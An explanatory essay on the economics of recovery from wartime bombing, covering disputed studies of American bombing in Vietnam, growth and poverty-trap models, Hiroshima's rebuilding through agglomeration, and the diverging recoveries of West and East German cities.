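According to the correction, Joan Barceló, Toan Luu Duc Huynh and Edmund Malesky found the error. Barceló and Malesky disagree about whether the lasting effects attributed to bombing near the border were caused by politics instead.

In 2021 Barceló argued that Vietnamese people who had experienced American bombing were more active in civic life decades later. Malesky and Nguyen replied in 2024 that this result came from coding and historical errors. They argue that the communist party was already stronger near the 17th parallel before the war, and that this, rather than the bombing, explains why people there later joined more social organisations.

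In *Omitted Variable Bias and Wartime Legacies* (2024), Barceló answered that his critics had left out essential geographic controls, which both his study and Miguel and Roland's include. Without these controls, distance from the border could reflect differences in terrain or climate that affect how people live today. In *Letter to JCRE Editors Regarding Errors in "Omitted Variables and Wartime Legacies"* (2024), Malesky and Nguyen then complained to the journal's editors that this reply had "very shaky foundations". They maintain that there is no link between bombing and civic engagement within the former South Vietnam.

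The journal's *Erratum* (2024) found that one claim in Barceló's reply depended on two coding mistakes and fails without them. The editors did not think this undermined all of his other claims, and they did not rule on who was right overall.

The dispute is about civic engagement, but the same problem could affect the results on poverty. If the party was stronger near the border, the post-war government may have favoured those districts with investment or jobs. That help would have made them better off by 1999, so the results would understate the damage from bombing. Bombed areas did receive extra electricity and state investment, but this could reflect either political favour or an ordinary effort to rebuild. Miguel and Roland adjust for geography and for population density in 1960–61, but not for pre-war politics.

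The same problem affects other studies that use the border in this way, such as *The Intergenerational Impacts of War* (Awaworyi Churchill, Smyth and Trinh, 2022), which estimates how bombing affected child labour among Vietnamese born after the war.

### Villages on either side of a rounding threshold

Le Thy Ha avoids relying on the border by adopting a design from the economists Dell and Querubin, which uses the rounding in the US military's security grades for hamlets in South Vietnam. The military combined answers to 169 questions about each hamlet into 19 scores, rounded each score to the nearest whole number, and then combined the rounded scores into a grade from A (very secure) to E (very insecure).

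Rounding could give nearly identical hamlets different grades. If two hamlets differed only on one of the 19 scores, with 3.49 and 3.51, rounding made those a 3 and a 4, which could be enough to change the grade. Hamlets just below the threshold for a higher grade suffered more air strikes in the next quarter than those just above it. The military does not appear to have used the scores to allocate anything else, so comparing hamlets on either side of a threshold is almost like comparing hamlets that were randomly assigned more or less bombing.

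The study links these hamlets to Vietnam's 2018 household survey. Most of its results come from 213 modern villages that each correspond to a single wartime hamlet. On average, strikes hit those hamlets in 29 percent of months.

In villages with this average level of bombing, the share of people in low-skilled work in 2018 was about 10.5 percentage points higher among those born after the war, and nearly 18 points higher among older people, than it would have been with no strikes. Low-skilled work here includes farming, fishing, craft and factory jobs, and basic services such as cleaning. Incomes were more than 50 percent lower in both age groups, and the poverty rate was 5.6 percentage points higher.

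Le Thy Ha found no significant lasting effect on population, or on the schooling of people born after the war, but the small sample could easily have missed such effects. The estimated effect on the share of younger people who finished secondary school is +2 percentage points, with a 95 percent range from −9 to +13. Among older people, bombing seems to have cut the share who finished high school by about 7 percentage points. Wartime disruption to primary schools may also explain some of the income gap. Adjusting for whether a village's children could attend primary school in 1970–71 reduces the estimated income loss for all ages together from 38 to about 28 percent.

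The study also concludes that bombed villages lag 1.3 to 1.6 generations behind in the shift to more skilled work. The effects on work appear among people born between 1945 and 1984, and the study divides those 39 years by the length of a generation, 25 to 30 years. The result measures roughly how many generations the bombing affected, not how far behind the villages are. It also depends on the earliest birth year included. If the data had started with people born in 1935 and shown the same effect, the result could have been almost two generations.

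### Could average bombing really halve incomes?

The instrument shares some of the weakness of distance from the border. Falling just below a threshold raised the share of months with strikes by 28 percentage points in these villages, but by only 4.4 points in Dell and Querubin's larger sample. Le Thy Ha acknowledges the discrepancy and points to the small number of villages. The F statistic is just under 10 for all ages together, 9 for the younger group and 4.5 for the older group.

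The study also cites its Anderson-Rubin test result as evidence that the instrument is strong. That test stays valid even when an instrument is weak, so the result supports only the narrower claim that the effect on income is not zero. It does not show that the estimated size is right.

The estimated loss for all ages together is 38 percent, with a range from 15 to 55 percent. This is smaller than the loss in either age group, although a combined figure would normally fall between the two. Part of the reason may be that the separate estimates use fewer villages, which Le Thy Ha says may have inflated them. In the 2016 survey, the losses are 27 percent for older people and 35 percent for younger people.

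Even a 38 percent loss is hard to reconcile with how much incomes vary. On this estimate, increasing bombing by one standard deviation would lower income by 0.63 log points, while the standard deviation of income across everyone in the sample is 0.62 log points. Bombing alone would then produce as much inequality as the sample contains, unless the heavily bombed villages had other advantages that cancelled most of its effect. A simple comparison without the instrument gives a loss of 4 percent for all ages and 8 percent for the younger group.

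The shift into low-skilled work can't explain much of the estimated income gap, though Le Thy Ha uses it to explain part of the loss. The income regressions already adjust for people's occupations, and the shift is also too small. About 63 percent of younger workers in the sample had low-skilled jobs, and the estimate implies that about 52 percent would have had them without the bombing. If those jobs paid half as much as other work, this increase would lower average income by about 7 percent.

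A rise in poverty of 5.6 points also looks small next to a halving of incomes, but the two are compatible. The official poverty line was so low that only 4.8 percent of households in the average village fell below it. If incomes follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, a 38 percent loss would have raised the poverty rate from 0.7 to 4.8 percent, an increase of about 4 points. A 52 percent loss would have raised it by between 4 and 5 points. (The estimate of 5.6 points must be slightly too high for a typical village, since it would imply a poverty rate below zero without the bombing.)

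However, this does little to distinguish a large loss from a small one. On the same assumptions, a 9 percent loss would have raised poverty by about 1.4 points, which is also within the poverty estimate's 95 percent range of 0.7 to 10.6 points.

### Can both studies be right?

The two studies differ in almost everything except the war:

| | District study (2011) | Village study (2026) |
|---|---|---|
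| Places | 584 districts | 213 villages |
| Region | All of Vietnam | Former South Vietnam |
| Measure of bombing | Bombs, missiles and rockets per square kilometre | Share of months with strikes |
| Instrument | Distance from the 17th parallel | Falling just below a security threshold |
| Main outcomes | Poverty and consumption, to 2002 | Type of work and income, in 2018 |

Le Thy Ha's suggestion that district averages hide the losses of individual villages is only partly convincing, because the averages include those losses. Suppose a district has two villages with equal incomes, and bombing cuts income in one of them by 40 percent. The district's average income falls by 20 percent, which should be detectable in a district study. The loss would be completely hidden only if the other village's income rose by 40 percent, perhaps because businesses and skilled workers moved there. Some of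 this may have happened. Bombing drove millions of rural southerners into the towns, although the government moved many people back to the countryside after the war.

Migration also makes the village results harder to interpret. The survey records where people lived in 2018, which may not be where they or their parents lived during the war. If the most skilled people left bombed villages for the cities, those villages would look poorer even if the people who left were doing well. The loss to the village would be real, but it would overstate the harm to the families who had lived there.

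The difference in region explains a little more of the gap between the studies' results. In Miguel and Roland's comparison without the instrument, heavier bombing was associated with less poverty in the former North, but there was no clear relationship in the former South. They suggest that the post-war government may have favoured bombed areas in the North. A study of the South alone should therefore find a weaker recovery. But their estimate of the effect of average bombing on poverty in the South is still close to zero, with a range from 1.9 points less poverty to 1.3 points more, so it does not support a very large loss.

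The most useful evidence is Le Thy Ha's check, which applies Miguel and Roland's bombing data and their instrument, distance from the border, to 2018 incomes in 248 districts. An average level of bombing reduced income by about 9 percent for people born after the war and 6 percent for older people. These losses are far smaller than the village estimates and much closer to the range from Miguel and Roland's study. There, the same instrument gives effects on 2002 consumption ranging from a loss of about 8 percent to a gain of about 7 percent.

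The 1999 poverty figures are harder to reconcile with an income loss of 6 to 9 percent. With 41 percent of people below the poverty line, a loss that large would probably have raised the poverty rate by 4 to 6 percentage points, but the highest estimate of the increase is 3.5. The studies therefore still disagree somewhat, but by a few percent of income rather than half of it.

A lasting loss of several percent wouldn't be unusual for the region. In Laos, *Collateral Damage* (2024) found 7.1 percent lower GDP per person for each standard deviation of extra bombing. But Vietnam's border districts are far from Hanoi and Ho Chi Minh City, where much of the later growth happened, and that distance could explain some or all of a 6 to 9 percent gap in 2018.

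## Why would a destroyed city grow back?

Incomes in a bombed place can recover because people save and invest, and because capital arrives from places that were not bombed. This explains why the survivors need not stay poor, but not why a city would regain its old size on its old site. Economists attribute that to the advantages of the site and of being near other people. Both kinds of explanation allow for some places never recovering.

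### Losing capital and losing productivity

The standard account of recovery uses the economist Robert Solow's growth model. With typical textbook values, output is

Y = A·K^(1/3)·L^(2/3)

where K is again physical capital, L is labour, and A reflects technology and institutions.

Suppose an economy has 300 units of capital, produces 100 units a year and invests 24 of them. Each year the labour force grows by 1 percent, technical progress adds 2 percent to output per head, and 5 percent of the capital wears out. The 24 units invested equal 8 percent of the capital, which is just enough to replace what wears out and keep capital growing at 3 percent a year, as fast as the economy.

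If bombing then destroys half the capital, output falls by only 21 percent, to 0.5^(1/3) of what it was, because all the workers are still there and share the remaining equipment. Investment falls to 19, but only 12 of that is needed to replace worn-out capital and keep the remaining 150 growing at the usual 3 percent. The other 7 raises capital growth to 7.7 percent in the first year.

As the capital stock grows, more of the investment goes to replacing what wears out, so the catching up slows. Near the long-run path, the gap closes by about 5.3 percent a year, which is (1 − 1/3) × (1% + 2% + 5%). At that rate, it halves in about 13 years (ln(2)/0.053).

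Suppose instead that a war leaves every building standing but lowers A by 20 percent, perhaps because courts stop enforcing contracts. Output falls by 20 percent at first, about as much as in the bombed economy. But investment drops to 19, while keeping the 300 of capital on its old path still takes 24, so the capital stock falls below that path. In the long run, output per head settles at 0.8^(3/2), or 72 percent, of its old path.

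| Years after the shock | Output lost if half the capital goes | Output lost if A falls by 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21% | 20% |
| 13 | 10% | 24% |
| 26 | 5% | 26% |
| 39 | 2% | 27% |
| Long run | 0% | 28% |

Nothing in the model reverses the fall in A. Real institutions can improve again, but the model doesn't include that process, so we can't use it to estimate how long that would take. Losing capital also does harm. The shortfalls in the middle column add up to more than three and a half years of output before the economy returns to its path.

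These results assume that people invest a fixed share of output, everyone who wants to work can, the economy neither borrows nor receives aid, and bombing does not affect A. The model also treats capital as interchangeable, so losing a power station reduces output by no more than losing warehouses of the same value. In reality, losing a power station could idle many undamaged factories, although repairing it would quickly bring them back into use. If the exponent on capital were one half instead of one third, output would fall by 29 percent at first and the gap would take about 17 years to halve.

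### Capital and people from elsewhere

A damaged district can recover much faster than this if the rest of its country is intact. Suppose a country consists of ten districts like the one above, and bombing destroys half of one district's capital stock. An extra machine there adds 59 percent more output than it would elsewhere, because many workers lack equipment. If investors can build wherever the return is highest, they favour the damaged district until capital per worker is equal everywhere.

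At that point every district has 95 percent of its former capital and produces about 1.7 percent less than before. The damaged district needs 135 of new capital to reach that level, and the country invests about 235 a year. A few years of partly redirected investment could complete the district's relative recovery.

Returning workers also speed up recovery. If half the district's workers had fled too, its output would have fallen to 50. Their return would raise it to 79 before anyone replaced any machines. But workers also move to where wages are higher, and wages are lower where workers have less equipment. If workers could move but capital could not, nearly half of them would leave the damaged district for good. Workers' incomes would recover, but the district would stay smaller.

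### Could newer equipment leave a place better off?

Factories and houses rebuilt after a war are newer than the ones the bombs destroyed. If they are also better, a damaged place could overtake an undamaged one that still uses its old equipment. Miguel and Roland cite Gilchrist and Williams (2004), who argue that a model with this feature fits the post-war recoveries of Japan and Germany better than the standard model.

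A place that produces more after rebuilding has not necessarily gained from the destruction. Suppose a mill owner has old looms worth $50,000. She could replace them with better ones for $100,000, but the improvement isn't worth the price. If a bomb destroys the old looms, she buys the better ones and her output rises, but she has still lost $50,000 of working equipment. The community could gain overall only if something had been blocking a worthwhile change, such as the owners of many small plots being unable to agree to combine them.

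After the war, Hiroshima's traditional sewing-needle makers invested in advanced foreign technology and competed with British products in Asia, according to the Japanese research project summarised in *2023 Fiscal Year Final Research Report*. But they might have modernised even if the city hadn't been bombed.

Evidence from Nagasaki suggests that cleared land gave little advantage. The bomb destroyed almost every building within 2 kilometres, but it fell on the outskirts and spared the centre. Businesses might have moved out to the large empty plots if these had been valuable enough, but Takeda and Yamagishi found no such shift. They suggest this was because Japanese builders had little ability to put up high-rises at the time and materials were short.

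### How a poverty trap works

The standard model assumes that people save the same share of their income however poor they are. Miguel and Roland also consider a version in which consumption cannot fall below a subsistence minimum, c. Very poor people then save only what is left after meeting it. Capital per head, k, stops growing if

A·k^α ≤ (n + δ)·k + c

The left side is output per head, and the right side is the investment needed to equip a growing population (n) and replace worn-out capital (δ), plus the subsistence minimum. The trap's threshold is the lowest k at which the two sides are equal. Faster population growth, faster wear and a higher subsistence minimum each raise the threshold.

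For example, suppose that output per head is 50·k^(1/3) dollars a year, where k is capital per head in dollars. The population grows by 1 percent a year, 5 percent of capital wears out each year, and people save 20 percent of their income if they can. Subsistence costs $440 a year. The threshold is then $1,000 of capital per head, because output is $500 at that level and the $60 left after subsistence is exactly enough to keep capital per head constant.

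A district with $1,331 of capital per head is above the threshold for growth. If bombing cuts that to $1,100, the district can still invest more than enough to recover. If bombing cuts it to $729, output falls to $450, which leaves $10 to invest when $44 is needed to keep capital per head from falling, so the district keeps getting poorer after the bombing stops.

Migration can prevent this. Suppose a neighbouring district of the same size still has $1,331 per head. If people can move freely, about 290 of every 1,000 workers leave the bombed district, until both districts have $1,030 per head and can grow. But if the neighbour had only $1,200, the average would be about $965, and both would decline. Free movement therefore keeps a single district from being trapped alone, but a country whose average is below the threshold will still decline.

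The state can get the same result by moving capital instead of people. Transferring $280 per head from the richer district to the bombed one leaves them with $1,051 and $1,009, both above the threshold. Miguel and Roland point out that a government could even rescue a country in which every district is below it. It would concentrate capital in one district until that district could grow, then pass the surplus on to the next. Private investors would not do this, because each considers only their own return. (The districts at the back of the queue might have a long wait.)

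In Vietnam, some heavily bombed provinces might have been stuck in a trap without the extra state investment they received.

### Why people return to the same site

None of this explains why a city should regain its former size. If bombing destroys half of a city's capital and drives away half its workers, each remaining worker has as much capital as before. Wages and returns on investment are then the same as elsewhere, so the standard model gives people no reason to come back.

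Davis and Weinstein compare three theories of what determines a city's size. One is random growth, in which each city's growth rate is random and does not depend on its current size. The theory is attractive mainly because it can explain Zipf's law, the tendency for a country's largest city to have about twice as many people as the second and three times as many as the third. But it also implies that city sizes follow a random walk, so a city that loses 40 percent of its people should on average stay 40 percent smaller than it would otherwise have been.

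If locational fundamentals determine a city's size instead, a city is large because of its harbour, river or plain. Bombs don't remove these, so people should return soon after the bombing stops, however severe it was.

The theory of agglomeration makes a less definite prediction. Firms in a large city can learn from each other, hire from a bigger pool of workers and save on transport to suppliers and customers. A city that stays large enough to offer these gains should grow back, but one that falls below a critical size may not.

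The recovery of Japan's bombed cities is strong evidence against random growth, but either of the other theories could explain it. To distinguish between them, Davis and Weinstein looked at which Japanese regions had been densely settled over the past 8,000 years. For the Stone Age, they used the number of archaeological sites as a rough measure of population. The correlation between a region's population density in 1998 and its earlier density was 0.53 for the Stone Age, 0.60 for the census of 725 and 0.76 for 1600.

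The economy changed over that time from hunting to rice farming to heavy industry, so lasting features of the land probably do much to explain why the same regions stayed dense. But an early lead can also last if each generation settles where the previous one built. Agglomeration seems to have become more important as Japan industrialised, since the five largest regions' share of the population rose from 18 percent in 1872 to 41 percent in 1998. Davis and Weinstein conclude that the land's lasting features determine which regions are dense, while agglomeration affects how concentrated the population becomes.

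This is a reasonable reading for the 39 large regions in the study. But a fertile plain might guarantee that a big city exists somewhere on it without determining where. Evidence from within a single city is more useful here, because its neighbourhoods have much the same climate, soil and access to the sea.

### How the centre of Hiroshima filled up again

Takeda and Yamagishi collected records for 174 blocks of Hiroshima, averaging about a third of a square kilometre each. The atomic bomb exploded near the centre, killed nearly everyone within a kilometre and destroyed almost every building within two. Survivors fled outwards. By November 1945, the districts more than 3 kilometres from the explosion had 42 percent more people than before, and the old centre had become the emptiest part of the city.

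They also cite the city government's estimate that 140,000 people, about 40 percent of the population, had died by the end of 1945. That is roughly twice the share in Davis and Weinstein's data, which count only immediate deaths. If the estimate is right, more of Hiroshima's recovery must have come from births and newcomers, and less from returning evacuees.

By 1950, the centre was again among the most crowded parts of the city. Takeda and Yamagishi compared each block's growth from 1945 to 1950 with its earlier losses, both in logarithms. As in the Japanese city regressions, a coefficient of 0 would mean no recovery and −1 a complete one. The estimate was −0.71. It was −0.84 after they adjusted for natural and built features of the blocks, and −0.90 when they also looked only at blocks within 3 kilometres of the centre.

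These figures show a strong but incomplete recovery. If a block lost 90 percent of its density relative to the rest of the city, a coefficient of −0.71 implies that it was back to only about half its old relative density by 1950, and −0.84 implies about 70 percent. The bomb may not explain all of the remaining gap, because people were already moving from the centre to the suburbs before the war.

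The block populations for 1945 to 1950 are also partly estimates, because the original records cover larger areas. Takeda and Yamagishi divided each area's population among its blocks using the share of buildings destroyed. The figures for individual blocks are therefore uncertain, but this method is unlikely to have produced the overall pattern. Employment recovered in much the same way, and the most expensive land was near Hacchobori, in the old centre, in both 1931 and 1959.

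Adjusting for altitude, slope, soil and distance to water moved the coefficient slightly closer to −1. It should have moved towards 0 if these natural advantages had drawn people back. The centre's historic attraction, Hiroshima Castle, probably didn't draw them back either, because it was in ruins. The site may still have had some advantage that the data miss, but it would have to vary within a few kilometres of flat river delta.

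Takeda and Yamagishi therefore built a model in which people choose where to live and work, taking account of wages, commuting and what they expect each block to be like in future. Using data from 1955 to 1975, they estimated that doubling the density of jobs in a block raises productivity there by about 14 percent, and that doubling the density of residents makes it more attractive to live in by about the same amount. (The paper gives 19 and 18 percent, but these are close to the elasticities themselves, and 2^0.19 is 1.14.)

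The model predicts population and employment in 1950 well, although it was estimated without that year's data. When the effects of density are turned off, it no longer predicts that the city centre recovers.

This result is only as reliable as the estimated effects of density, which are large. The estimated elasticity of productivity with respect to density is 0.19, compared with 0.03 to 0.08 in one survey of earlier work, though some recent studies have found values closer to 0.19. The estimate assumes that the underlying advantages of central and outlying blocks did not change at systematically different rates after 1955. If better roads or new offices made the centre more productive independently of density, the model would wrongly attribute some of that gain to density. The exercise is good evidence that agglomeration mattered, but it doesn't rule out a substantial role for the site.

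### When recovery depends on expecting it

If people want to be near other people, whether they return depends on whether they expect others to. Suppose that a Hiroshima shopkeeper could earn 80 a month on the outskirts. In the centre she would earn 60 if nobody else came back, rising steadily with the share who returned to 100 if everyone did. She should return only if she expects more than half of the others to. Either expectation would prove correct if every shopkeeper shared it, because they would all return if they expected the others to, and all stay away if they expected the centre to stay empty.

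Takeda and Yamagishi found a second outcome of this kind in their model. With the same bomb damage and the same sites, the old centre ends up with even fewer people than it had just after the bombing. The city instead grows around Niho-machi, a block near the port that was home to the company now called Mazda. This does not show how likely such an outcome was in 1945.

Something like this seems to have happened in Yokohama. Takeda and Yamagishi cite Takano (2023), who found that the city's centre moved to an area with better transport after the US Army requisitioned the old one for nearly ten years. The old centre kept its natural advantages, but businesses could not return to it while everyone was deciding where to go.

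People in Hiroshima at first had little reason for optimism. According to one rumour, nothing would grow there for 75 years. Takeda and Yamagishi suggest several things that may have changed people's minds, including the city's reconstruction plan, the quick repair of the trams, the memory of the castle as the heart of the city and a popular story of rebuilding. The plan could have mattered even though the city had little money to carry it out. The city's 1947 reconstruction budget was 0.56 billion yen, against an estimated total cost of 23 billion.

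This evidence is indirect, because nobody surveyed residents in 1946 about what they expected. In the model, people correctly foresee how the city will develop. In another simulation, they expected the pre-war pattern to return, and the centre also recovered.

### A temporary shock that lasted

In south-western Germany, a barrier to refugees that lasted about three years changed where people live for at least seventy. After the Second World War, some 12 million people, mostly ethnic Germans, fled or were expelled from eastern Europe and Germany's former eastern territories. The United States admitted refugees to its occupation zone, while France kept nearly all of them out of its zone until 1948.

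*The Long-Run Effects of Immigration* (Ciccone and Nimczik, 2024) compared 218 municipalities within 15 kilometres of the border between the two zones. Population density had been the same on both sides since at least 1871, and incomes and property values were similar before the war. By 1950, population density was about 20 percent higher on the American side, and the gap was about the same in 2020, long after the border had disappeared.

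If natural advantages alone determined density, the refugees and their descendants should have spread out until the two sides were equally dense again, as before the war. The American side is now also richer, with 13 percent higher output per worker, 8 percent higher hourly wages and 12 percent higher rents. Ciccone and Nimczik attribute this to agglomeration, arguing that the extra people made firms more productive and that the higher wages then kept people there despite the higher rents.

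Other differences between the zones could also have had lasting effects. The United States had drawn the border so that a main highway fell entirely on its side. Ciccone and Nimczik therefore drew imaginary borders beside other German highways, and found no similar gaps in density. The French dismantled more factories, but the differences remained after adjusting for this. The refugees had schooling much like that of the local population, so they didn't raise the level of education.

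The evidence for a lasting gap in density is convincing, but that gap probably can't explain the whole gap in productivity. Even with the strong effects that Takeda and Yamagishi estimated for Hiroshima, 20 percent more density would raise output per worker by less than 4 percent. With more typical estimates, the increase would be 1.5 percent at most. University education eventually became somewhat more common on the American side, so better-educated people moving there may account for some of the rest.

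Expectations may help explain why this shock lasted when the damage to Japanese cities mostly did not. Takeda and Yamagishi suggest that people tend to expect a bombed city to return to its old pattern, but don't always expect this after other kinds of shock. This fits the German case quite well, since the refugees could not go back to their old homes and had no particular reason to expect the two sides of a former military border to become equal again. The barrier also affected where people settled, whereas the bombing mainly destroyed buildings. Once towns had built homes for the newcomers, the newcomers had less reason to leave.

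### What survived the bombs

Bombed cities usually kept much of what they needed to rebuild. Most kept all of these things to some degree, so it is hard to show how much each contributed to recovery. The evidence is most direct for the role of people.

The census counts show that many survivors stayed on the edge of Hiroshima, close enough to return. But newcomers did much of the rebuilding. On Hondori, a well-known shopping street, only about 28 percent of the shops in 1958 had been in the same place before the war. The rest had opened since the bombing.

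The evidence on skills is descriptive. The research project that studied the needle makers found that light industries such as food processing led Hiroshima's economy until heavy industry recovered in the mid-1950s. This suggests that people were using skills they already had, but nobody has measured how much slower the recovery would have been without those skills.

Land titles also survived, although many plots changed shape. According to the World Bank's *What Hiroshima's recovery can teach modern cities about urban land* (2024), the city set aside space for roads and parks and redistributed the remaining land among its former owners. Takeda and Yamagishi tested whether returning owners could explain the recovery. They assumed that landowners had made up 20 percent of the pre-war population, probably more than twice the true share, and that every surviving landowner returned to their old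 block. Even these assumptions did not produce a strong recovery of the centre without agglomeration. But secure titles may still have helped by letting newcomers buy or rent land without a dispute over who owned it.

Only part of the street plan survived, because land redistribution and the building of Peace Boulevard changed the layout considerably. The centre still recovered, so it evidently did not need all of the old plan. The tram network came back quickly, but distance to a station does not explain which blocks regained their population.

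No study has directly tested how much buried pipes and cables helped. Those that survived must have made rebuilding cheaper, but the outskirts of Hiroshima had comparable infrastructure, so the pipes and cables can't easily explain why people chose the centre.

Local government clearly kept working. An account by the City of Hiroshima describes how Shinzo Hamai, head of the rationing section, stayed day and night in the burned-out city hall to organise the distribution of rice balls and dried bread from the countryside. He became the city's first publicly elected mayor two years later. The account is direct evidence that officials could still feed people, but not that they drove the later recovery. The city provided only 3,000 public housing units between 1945 and 1950, and adjusting for their location hardly changes the results. The national government and its property law may have mattered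 more, but comparing cities within Japan can't show how much.

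## Did bombed places elsewhere recover too?

Many bombed places elsewhere recovered, but often less completely than Japan's cities. West German cities had made up about half of their relative loss by 1963, while researchers could detect no recovery in East German cities. In Normandy, the places with the longest fighting eventually outgrew their old trend. Laos and Cambodia show more signs of lasting harm, apparently because many of the bombs never exploded. In London and Tokyo, the worst-hit neighbourhoods were still somewhat poorer than others decades later.

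### West and East German cities

The war destroyed about 40 percent of the homes in Germany's larger cities, much as it did in Japan. Air raids killed an estimated 410,000 people and made seven million homeless. From March 1942, Britain aimed its bombers at town centres rather than particular factories, and often picked towns that were easy to see from the air or had old centres that would burn well. Choosing targets this way made it less likely that the bombing systematically hit the fastest-growing cities.

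*The Strategic Bombing of German Cities during World War II* (Brakman, Garretsen and Schramm, 2003) applies Davis and Weinstein's method to 103 cities, 81 in West Germany and 22 in East Germany. It uses the share of homes destroyed as its instrument rather than deaths, because the death counts include many prisoners of war, foreign workers and refugees, who often had no access to shelters.

As before, 0 means no recovery and −1 means full recovery. The standard errors below are calculated from the published t-values, and the last one is approximate.

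| Cities and period | Coefficient (standard error) | Share of the loss regained, 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| West, 1946–50 | −0.42 (0.10) | 22% to 62% |
| West, 1946–63 | −0.52 (0.10) | 33% to 71% |
| East, 1946–50 | +0.05 (0.06) | −17% to +7% |
| East, 1946–64 | 0.00 (0.15) | −30% to +30% |

Suppose again that the war left a city 0.30 log points, or 26 percent, below its expected size. By 1963 a typical West German city would have regained 0.156 log points and still been about 13 percent too small. A typical East German city would still have been 26 percent too small. Adjusting for pre-war growth does not change the West German estimate.

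Brakman and colleagues call the effect of the war on West German cities temporary because their coefficient lies between 0 and −1, which means that part of the gap left by the war had closed. In their model, a gap that has partly closed will keep closing. But most of the measured recovery had happened by 1950. If the gap had kept closing at the same pace, about 10 percent of it would have been left in 1963, whereas the estimate is 48 percent. One explanation is that evacuees came home quickly and little recovery happened after that.

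A footnote in the paper points the same way. It reports that over periods as long as 35 years, the war no longer has any effect on city growth. But growth in their equation is measured from 1946, so if growth up to 1981 really had nothing to do with wartime losses, the cities had made up none of those losses by then. (With so long a period, the estimate may simply be too noisy to show an effect.)

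Refugees probably explain part of the shortfall. About 3.1 million of them lived in the 81 West German cities in 1960. They made up a larger share of the population in cities that had lost less during the war, presumably because those cities had housing for them. Their arrival reduced the bombed cities' share of the national population, even in cities that had rebuilt all their housing.

Recovery therefore looks much better when measured by a city's own population than by its size relative to other cities. Only 30 percent of the West German cities had at least as many people in 1946 as in 1939, but 90 percent did by 1960. In East Germany, the share was about 40 percent in 1946 and hardly changed afterwards.

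### Was it the planned economy?

Brakman and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the two economic systems. A builder will replace a destroyed house only if the new one is worth more than it costs to build. In West Germany, owners had secure property rights, banks that could lend to them, and tax relief for rebuilding. Builders put up 3.1 million homes there between 1950 and 1961, compared with 0.5 million in East Germany, a large gap even per person.

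The East German government spent its scarce investment funds on rapid industrialisation. It founded new industrial towns such as Eisenhüttenstadt and encouraged workers to move there, while many bombed city centres decayed. Some ruined buildings also belonged to people who had left for the West, so nobody still living nearby had both the right and the incentive to rebuild them.

The two governments differed at least as much in what they chose to build as in how far they relied on markets. Even in West Germany, public money paid for more than half of housing construction in the 1950s. Rebuilding a home there cost 12,000 marks on average, and rents covered that only with government support.

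Within West Germany, however, the support did not go mainly to the most damaged places. The formula favoured large cities, including ones full of refugees but with little damage. When Brakman and colleagues control for an estimate of each city's support, the recovery coefficient changes only from −0.52 to −0.58, and cities that got more support grew more slowly. As in Japan, this doesn't show how the cities would have fared without any support.

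The gap between East and West had already opened by 1950, which fits poorly with the idea that their economic systems caused it. The two states were only a year old, and West Germany passed its main housing law that same year, so the housing policy of the 1950s explains little of the early western recovery. Conditions under the four occupying powers may have mattered more, but the study has no data on them.

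The division of Germany also cut the East off from its markets. Many of its main railways and roads, which had connected western Germany with eastern Europe, became much less useful. *The Costs of Remoteness* (Redding and Sturm, 2006) found that after division, West German cities near the new border grew substantially more slowly than other West German cities, which suggests that losing nearby markets can hold a city back for decades. Many East Germans also moved to the West before 1961.

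The estimates compare badly damaged East German cities with less damaged ones, so a slump that hit them all equally would not by itself explain the result. The slump would have to hit the damaged cities hardest, or leave so little demand for housing that hardly anyone rebuilt. The second possibility is plausible but would be very hard to distinguish from the effects of central planning.

In *Looking for Multiple Equilibria in Russian Urban System*, Mikhailova (2013) studied a second planned economy, the Soviet Union, where some cities had grown because of wartime evacuees or nearby labour camps. After Stalin's death the state abolished the camp system and lifted many restrictions on movement, but on average these cities did not shrink back. This fits the idea that city sizes adjust slowly under central planning. But the comparison with bombing is loose, because the effects of extra people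 and investment may last longer than those of damage, as they did with the refugees in south-western Germany.

The East German evidence comes from only 21 cities, all in one country, so the safest conclusion is that recovery from bombing is not automatic. It depends on somebody having the means and a reason to rebuild, and both were scarce in East Germany.

### Empty workplaces and missing homes

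Even in West Germany, the loss of housing held back industry for years. Vonyó (2012), in *The bombing of Germany*, studied regional growth between 1939 and 1950 and found that urban factories could not use all their equipment because too few workers could live nearby. Rural industry, meanwhile, gained so many workers that output per worker fell.

Suppose a city's factories have room for 1,000 workers, but after the bombing only 700 can find homes within reach. Housing another 300 workers could raise output by about 43 percent, while buying more machines would not raise it at all.

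When surviving equipment sits idle only for lack of workers, a damaged economy can grow much faster than the standard growth model predicts once people rebuild what the workers need. It can also stay depressed for longer if people rebuild other things first. Vonyó found that the economy remained badly dislocated for as long as the cities lacked housing.

### Did the ranking of German cities change for good?

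Davis and Weinstein found no convincing evidence that Japanese cities could settle at more than one stable size. When Bosker and colleagues ran a version of the same test on German cities, their results favoured two stable sizes. Unlike the Japanese study, they also allowed each city's growth to depend on other cities. Without this dependence, the evidence for two sizes was weaker.

ATown's neighbours plausibly affect its recovery. A bombed town may recover if a large city nearby still buys its goods, but not if bombers have flattened that city too. Davis and Weinstein's test doesn't distinguish between these situations, so it could have missed a second stable city size in Japan, and nobody seems to have checked whether it did.

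*A Century of Shocks* (Bosker, Brakman and colleagues, 2006) followed 62 large West German cities year by year from 1925 to 1999. Between 1925 and 1939 the average city moved less than two places in the ranking by size, but during the war it moved almost five. The war destroyed almost 80 percent of Würzburg, which fell 17 places.

Some of these moves reversed. Flensburg, near the Danish border, rose 21 places during the war and fell 21 places after it. But the researchers conclude that cities the war hit relatively hard generally did not regain their old position. The population also became more evenly spread across the 62 cities and never returned to the pre-war pattern.

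This seems to contradict the earlier finding of a temporary effect, which came from three of the same four researchers. The totals help to reconcile the two findings. The 62 cities had 40.7 percent of West Germany's population in 1935, 28.6 percent in 1945 and 34.9 percent in 1955, so they regained about half of the lost share within ten years, close to the estimate in the table above. Their share then fell again, to 27.9 percent in 1999.

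That later decline had little to do with the bombing, because people in many rich countries were moving to suburbs and smaller towns. Bosker and colleagues note that populations also became more evenly spread in other developed countries. If we judge German cities in 1999 by their position in 1939, we risk blaming the war for losses that would have happened anyway.

### Choosing the path to compare with

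Many studies of recovery assume that without the war, a city would have kept growing as it had before. That assumption is often reasonable over five years but can be badly wrong over forty.

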